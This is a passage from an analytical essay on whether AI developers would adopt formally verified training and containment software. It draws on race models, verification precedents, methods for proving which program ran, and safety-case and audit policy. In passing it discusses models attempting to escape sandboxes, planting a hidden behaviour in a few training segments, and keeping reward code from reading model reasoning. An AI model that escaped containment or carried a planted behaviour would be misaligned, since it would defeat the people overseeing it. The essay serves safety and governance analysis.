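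Suppose every team's capability is public, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must set its own safety just below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)·s, because the leader succeeds with probability s. The runner-up has no reason to cut corners as long as

```
s − Δ  ≤  (1 − e) · s        which means        s  ≤  Δ / e
```

The leader therefore sets its safety level at Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, or at 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would raise the safety level to 0.6.

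The model is not based on data. It also assumes a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. Its most useful assumption here is that precautions slow developers down, because verified code doesn't have to. A finished verified component that runs as fast as the usual one does not lower a developer's score. Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage, and fast verified components would fit that description.

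### Code that changes every week

A proof applies to one version of a program. The team that verified the seL4 operating-system kernel recorded in unusual detail how much work later changes took. Small local optimisations were easy to re-verify. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a person-week to re-verify. Another feature affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the proof, and re-verification took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

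Frequent changes to the code can make verification too expensive even when the first proof is cheap. In the invented example, suppose the percentage point applies to one year of use and the first proof costs 0.5. If re-proving each week's changes costs 5% of that, or 0.025, the year's changes add 52 × 0.025 = 1.3. The total of 1.8 exceeds the developer's gain of 1, so the developer declines again. At 1% a week, the total is 0.76 and the developer accepts.

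AI systems may bring real projects closer to the lower figure. According to a June 2026 talk on Lean, Microsoft's proofs about SymCrypt adapt as engineers rewrite the code for particular processors. Son Ho, who works on the project, said his team was verifying code faster than it could write it. This is a team member's remark about cryptography, where each function's purpose stays the same while the code changes. In a training program, the purpose often changes too, and someone then has to revise both the specification and the proof.

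Verification also saves some work. The seL4 team pointed out that it eliminates one common kind of change, fixing implementation bugs.

### Verified software that found users

seL4 is the small central program of an operating system, which controls what other programs can do with the computer's memory and processor. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, gives the size of the original effort. The proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C and took 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 27 lines for each line of code it covered. Design, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years, including the invention of new tools. Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* dates the proof's completion to 2009. The group has since extended it to binary code, security properties and more types of processor.

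The seL4 team thought it could verify a second, similar system with much less effort. It estimated 8 person-years for the program and its proof, about twice a standard estimate for writing seL4 without any proof. That effort would help a developer avoid many faults. Student projects and work on another processor had already exposed 16 faults in seL4's C code, and verification then exposed another 144.

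seL4 did not have to be slow, either. It could pass a message between programs in 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for hand-written assembly code in a similar system, though the team had not yet added this fast version to the verified code. Its early users had unusual security needs. For example, DARPA, the American military's research agency, funded a project that put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter to make the helicopter harder to hack.

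Some makers of aircraft and nuclear equipment have adopted CompCert, a verified C compiler. Its compiled code usually runs somewhat slower than code from an ordinary compiler at its most aggressive optimisation settings. But some manufacturers of safety-critical software had been turning optimisation off so that they could compare the compiled code with its source, and CompCert's verified optimisations made their programs faster. Whether verified code is slower therefore depends on what the customer would otherwise have used.

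Web browsers spread verified code much more widely. Firefox adopted functions from HACL*, a verified cryptographic library, and Chrome adopted arithmetic code generated by Fiat Cryptography, a verified tool. The new functions did the same jobs as the old ones at competitive speeds, so engineers could swap them in without changing the rest of the browser. Hardly any users asked for this or noticed it. The browser makers wanted to avoid arithmetic bugs that tests easily miss.

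Amazon took a different approach with Cedar, a language for rules about who may use which files and services. Its engineers wrote a short model of the language in Lean and proved properties of it, such as that a rule forbidding an action always overrides a rule permitting it. The production code is in Rust, and the engineers test it against the model on many random inputs. They have no proof that the two always agree, but they can change the Rust code without proving each new version correct.

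Another Amazon service, AWS Clean Rooms, uses SampCert, the verified library that adds random noise to statistics. According to the talk on Lean, SampCert has more than 12,000 lines of proofs and draws one common kind of noise more than twice as fast as diffprivlib, an unverified library.

According to Inc. Russia, Apple verified a cryptographic library, but its engineers are cautious about updating it because audits take so long. That may be a worthwhile tradeoff for cryptography, where the standards rarely change, but a training team that had to wait for an audit before each experiment would soon stop using the verified version.

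| Software | Competitive speed | Stable code | Clear specification | Demand from customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Yes | Fairly | Yes, written for the project | Yes, from high-security users |
| CompCert | Yes, for users who avoided optimisation | Yes | Yes | Yes, from makers of safety-critical products |
| Browser cryptography | Yes | Yes | Yes, in public standards | Little |
| Cedar | Yes | No | Yes, a short model | Some |
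| Training software | For some parts | Rarely | For some parts | Almost none |

All four precedents had competitive speed and a clear specification. Browser cryptography succeeded with little demand from customers, and Cedar succeeded although its code keeps changing. But all four are successes, so they can't show how many verified programs had the same advantages and still found no users.

### What training software lacks

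Speed is a problem only for some kinds of verification. No company would accept the 80,000-fold slowdown of TorchLean's fully defined arithmetic, but proving that an existing GPU kernel matches a plain reference version doesn't slow the kernel down.

The parts of a learning system also differ in how often they change. The definition of a matrix product stays the same, but engineers rewrite the GPU kernels that compute it for each new generation of chips, and researchers keep adjusting data, rewards and training methods. A good mixture of training data has no exact specification of the kind that exists for gradients and masks. Amazon's method with Cedar would suit the parts that change fastest. Developers could prove properties of a short model of the training step, then test the production code against that model.

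The lack of outside demand may be the hardest problem. Banks run the encryption software they buy and can insist on a verified version. But when they buy access to a language model, they never run the training program, and a proof about its gradients wouldn't show them how the model behaves.

Containment software is an exception. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training models inside sandboxes and virtual machines, on clusters cut off from the internet. The company has its strongest models try to break out. These layers are ordinary software, and people can state their purpose exactly, for example that no message from a training machine reaches the internet. Since the Hugging Face attack in July, developers have had a pressing reason to want that isolation. A proof could also cover escape routes that no model had tried.

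seL4's designers built it to enforce exactly this kind of separation, but it is tiny compared with the cloud software that runs large training clusters. Engineers would have to move the critical barrier into a small verified component, because they couldn't verify everything on either side of it. Even then, the hardware would remain in the trusted base.

### Showing rivals which program ran

A company has less reason to match a precaution it can't observe. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* complained that the company makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It also said that OpenAI's pause in September had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

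A company could publish a verified training program and run a different one. As a first step toward ruling this out, it can publish a fingerprint of the program, the data and the weights it saves at regular intervals. A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short string computed from a file. It is practically impossible to find a different file with the same fingerprint, so the company can't later change its account of which files it used.

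An inspector could then repeat part of the run. Suppose the saved weights divide training into 10,000 segments. The inspector picks 300 at random, reruns each with the verified program from the weights saved at its start, and checks that the result matches the next saved weights. This takes 3% of the original computation. If the company used a different program for 1% of the segments, the chance of missing all of them is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. If it changed one segment, the inspector has a 3% chance of finding it, and a single segment may be enough to plant a hidden behaviour. Repeating the whole run would catch that change but double the computation.

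An honest company could fail an exact comparison because of rounding on parallel hardware. A tolerance solves that problem but allows small deliberate changes that add up over thousands of segments. Fixing the order of every addition makes exact comparison possible but usually slows the computation. In reinforcement learning, the company must also record everything the model received from outside programs.

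Hardware attestation avoids repeating the work. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip, and the chip uses the key to sign a fingerprint of the program it has loaded. Nvidia sells data centre processors with this feature. Signing takes almost no time, and most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data as it moves between chips. Since the fingerprint is taken from compiled code, the inspector must also compile the verified source code and check that its fingerprint matches.

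Attestation is weak against someone with physical access to the hardware. Engineers designed it mainly to protect customers who rent computers, but here the party with a motive to cheat owns the computers and can take them apart. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from processors by attaching equipment to a server's memory.

Zero-knowledge proofs need no trusted chip. They are cryptographic proofs that convince a reader that a computation took place as claimed, without revealing the private data in it. They depend on the fact that checking a calculation can be much cheaper than doing it. To check a claim that A·B = C, for example, an inspector can choose a random column r and compare A·(B·r) with C·r:

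```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    claimed C = | 19  22 |    r = | 0 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |                | 43  51 |        | 1 |

A·(B·r) = (22, 50)        C·r = (22, 51)        so the claim is false
```

The choice r = (1, 0) would have missed this error. If each entry of r is randomly 0 or 1, one check catches any wrong product at least half the time, so 20 checks all miss it less than once in a million times. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, one check takes about 1/5,500 as much work as multiplying them.

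With this simple check, the inspector sees the matrices. A zero-knowledge proof hides them behind cryptographic commitments, but producing one takes the developer a lot of computation. The developer has to express every step of training, including rounding and ReLU, as equations over whole numbers, and then prove that they all hold. If this multiplied the work by 1,000, a one-month training run would take about 83 years to prove on the same machines. The method is more promising for small, critical calculations than for a whole frontier training run.

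### What secrecy allows

Even a trusted inspector may not be allowed to read the program. In October 2026, Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had office space and internal access at Anthropic. They could see roughly what the company's own risk assessors see, but not the architecture of its models. A graph like TorchLean's describes the architecture completely, so these evaluators couldn't read a theorem about such a graph. A person familiar with such negotiations also told Reuters that information companies regard as valuable property is sometimes relevant to a model's risks.

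A zero-knowledge proof can hide the architecture, but the specification has to stay public, because rivals would learn nothing from a proof that a secret program met a secret specification. A rule that the reward must not depend on the model's reasoning would be a good specification to publish, since people can read and judge it without knowing anything about the network.

The race model adds a reason to be careful about what else companies disclose. Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. If enmity is 1 and capabilities vary between 0 and 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

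| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's can maintain full safety, whereas a leader that sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. But more disclosure sometimes lowers the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when all capabilities are public.

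Evidence about which program ran can reveal a company's precautions without revealing its lead over competitors. OpenAI has gone further and decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a step towards shared thresholds. Publishing progress helps if the companies agree to limits, but otherwise it lets each of them see how closely the others are following.

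### What laws and pledges require

As of late 2026, most of the pressure on developers comes through audits and written safety arguments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed in September, as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They could adopt verified components at those meetings, but the accord as reported does not call for this.

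Embedded evaluators could do more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he runs, to giving outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Among other things, they would assess training pipelines as well as finished models. An evaluator with enough access could compare the fingerprint of the running program with that of the verified one without advanced cryptography. The pledge doesn't require proofs, and the limits on METR's access suggest that even this simple comparison would need further negotiation. In Reuters' report, experts also questioned the independence of evaluators whom the companies choose.

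*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and pacing of the whole field. Amodei also argues that good practices spread through competition for staff. He writes that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, those companies become more interested in it. Verified code could spread the same way if researchers cared about it. In the invented example, if better recruits were worth 2.5 units to the developer, its gain would rise from 1 to 3.5, above the 3 needed to justify adopting verified code. Amodei's evidence is his own experience at a company that benefits from this reputation.

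On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to prepare structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a distant aim and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

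According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's Chinese press summary of OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines, a member of another team must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument. Any senior leader who reviews it can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time, and auditors get enough access to check the argument's claims. The measures described include reviews of training data, repairs to faulty training environments and tamper-proof records of what agents did, but not machine-checked proof.

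Proofs still fit most naturally in safety cases. The claim that a model won't try to escape has to rest on experiments and judgement, but a theorem could support the claim that the reward code can't read the model's reasoning. The author of the dissenting report could then concentrate on whether it is the right theorem to prove. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing its releases. The company has therefore accepted some delay in return for better evidence, so it might adopt proofs that are quick to produce.

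Legislation could require such evidence. Under the EU AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, including with simulated attacks, and reduce serious risks. Providers of high-risk systems must document them and make them appropriately accurate and robust. A developer could offer a machine-checked proof as part of its evidence, but the Act doesn't require one.

Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits, and California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to register with the state. Rules about who audits a developer affect the use of verified code only indirectly. If a company promises in its safety plan to keep reasoning away from the reward code, an auditor could ask for a proof, test results, or just a signed statement from the engineers. Adoption would depend more on which of these the auditor accepts than on the audit requirement itself.

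### The case for shared components

Companies could avoid much of the cost by sharing verified code. In the invented example, no single developer will pay 3 to gain 1, but five developers who split the cost would each pay 0.6 to gain 1. Each would gain even more if the other four paid, so the project may never start without a government, a charity or an industry body to fund it.

There are precedents for this. Browser makers use open cryptographic code that university researchers helped to write. According to the talk on Lean, a non-profit with 20 engineers develops Lean. That non-profit, Signal and a charity called the Beneficial AI Foundation are working together on Signal Shot, a project to verify Signal's messaging software.

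A shared training library could provide plain reference versions of common operations, with gradients proved correct and agreed outputs for awkward cases such as a fully masked row. It could also include standard specifications for masks and for the separation of rewards from reasoning. Each company could keep its optimised GPU kernels secret and check privately that they match the public references. Outsiders could read what the check was supposed to prove, but they would still need some evidence that the company had done it.

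In the race model, a component that helps every team equally doesn't change any team's lead, so no team would fall behind by adopting it or get ahead by refusing it. But a mistake in a shared specification would affect every company at once, whereas separate teams might have made different mistakes. Open specifications reduce this risk only if several people outside the project read them.

### Could a mandate backfire?

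Some of the same reasoning counts against making verification compulsory. In the race model with public capabilities and an enmity of 1, a careful leader with a lead of 0.5 has a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If a law applies only to the leader and reduces its capability by 0.2, the lead shrinks to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. The verified code would then have to prevent more than 20 percentage points of risk to outweigh the competitive pressure the law added. If the law slowed both teams equally, the lead would stay at 0.5 and every fault prevented would reduce the overall risk.

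A law requiring verified code can slow careful companies most, even if it applies to everyone. A careful developer would write demanding specifications and spend months proving that its code met them, while a careless one could prove something trivial and receive the same certificate, as happened with the AI-written programs whose specifications guaranteed nothing. A developer outside the law's reach would not verify its code at all. OpenAI makes a related argument that shared standards are essential to keep caution from putting a company at a disadvantage. But large developers also benefit from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, so their support for common standards is weak evidence that a particular standard is fair.

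A requirement to verify the whole training system would be premature, since nobody has proved a complete frontier training run correct. Regulators would have to stop every such run or accept a very loose meaning of "verified". They could instead start with a few properties that have short public specifications and whose failure mainly harms people other than the developer, such as the separation of rewards from reasoning. The government could publish the specification and pay for a first open component with a proof that it meets the specification. It could then require developers to use that component or show that their own code meets the same specification. A careless company couldn't comply by proving a trivial theorem, because it wouldn't choose what to prove.
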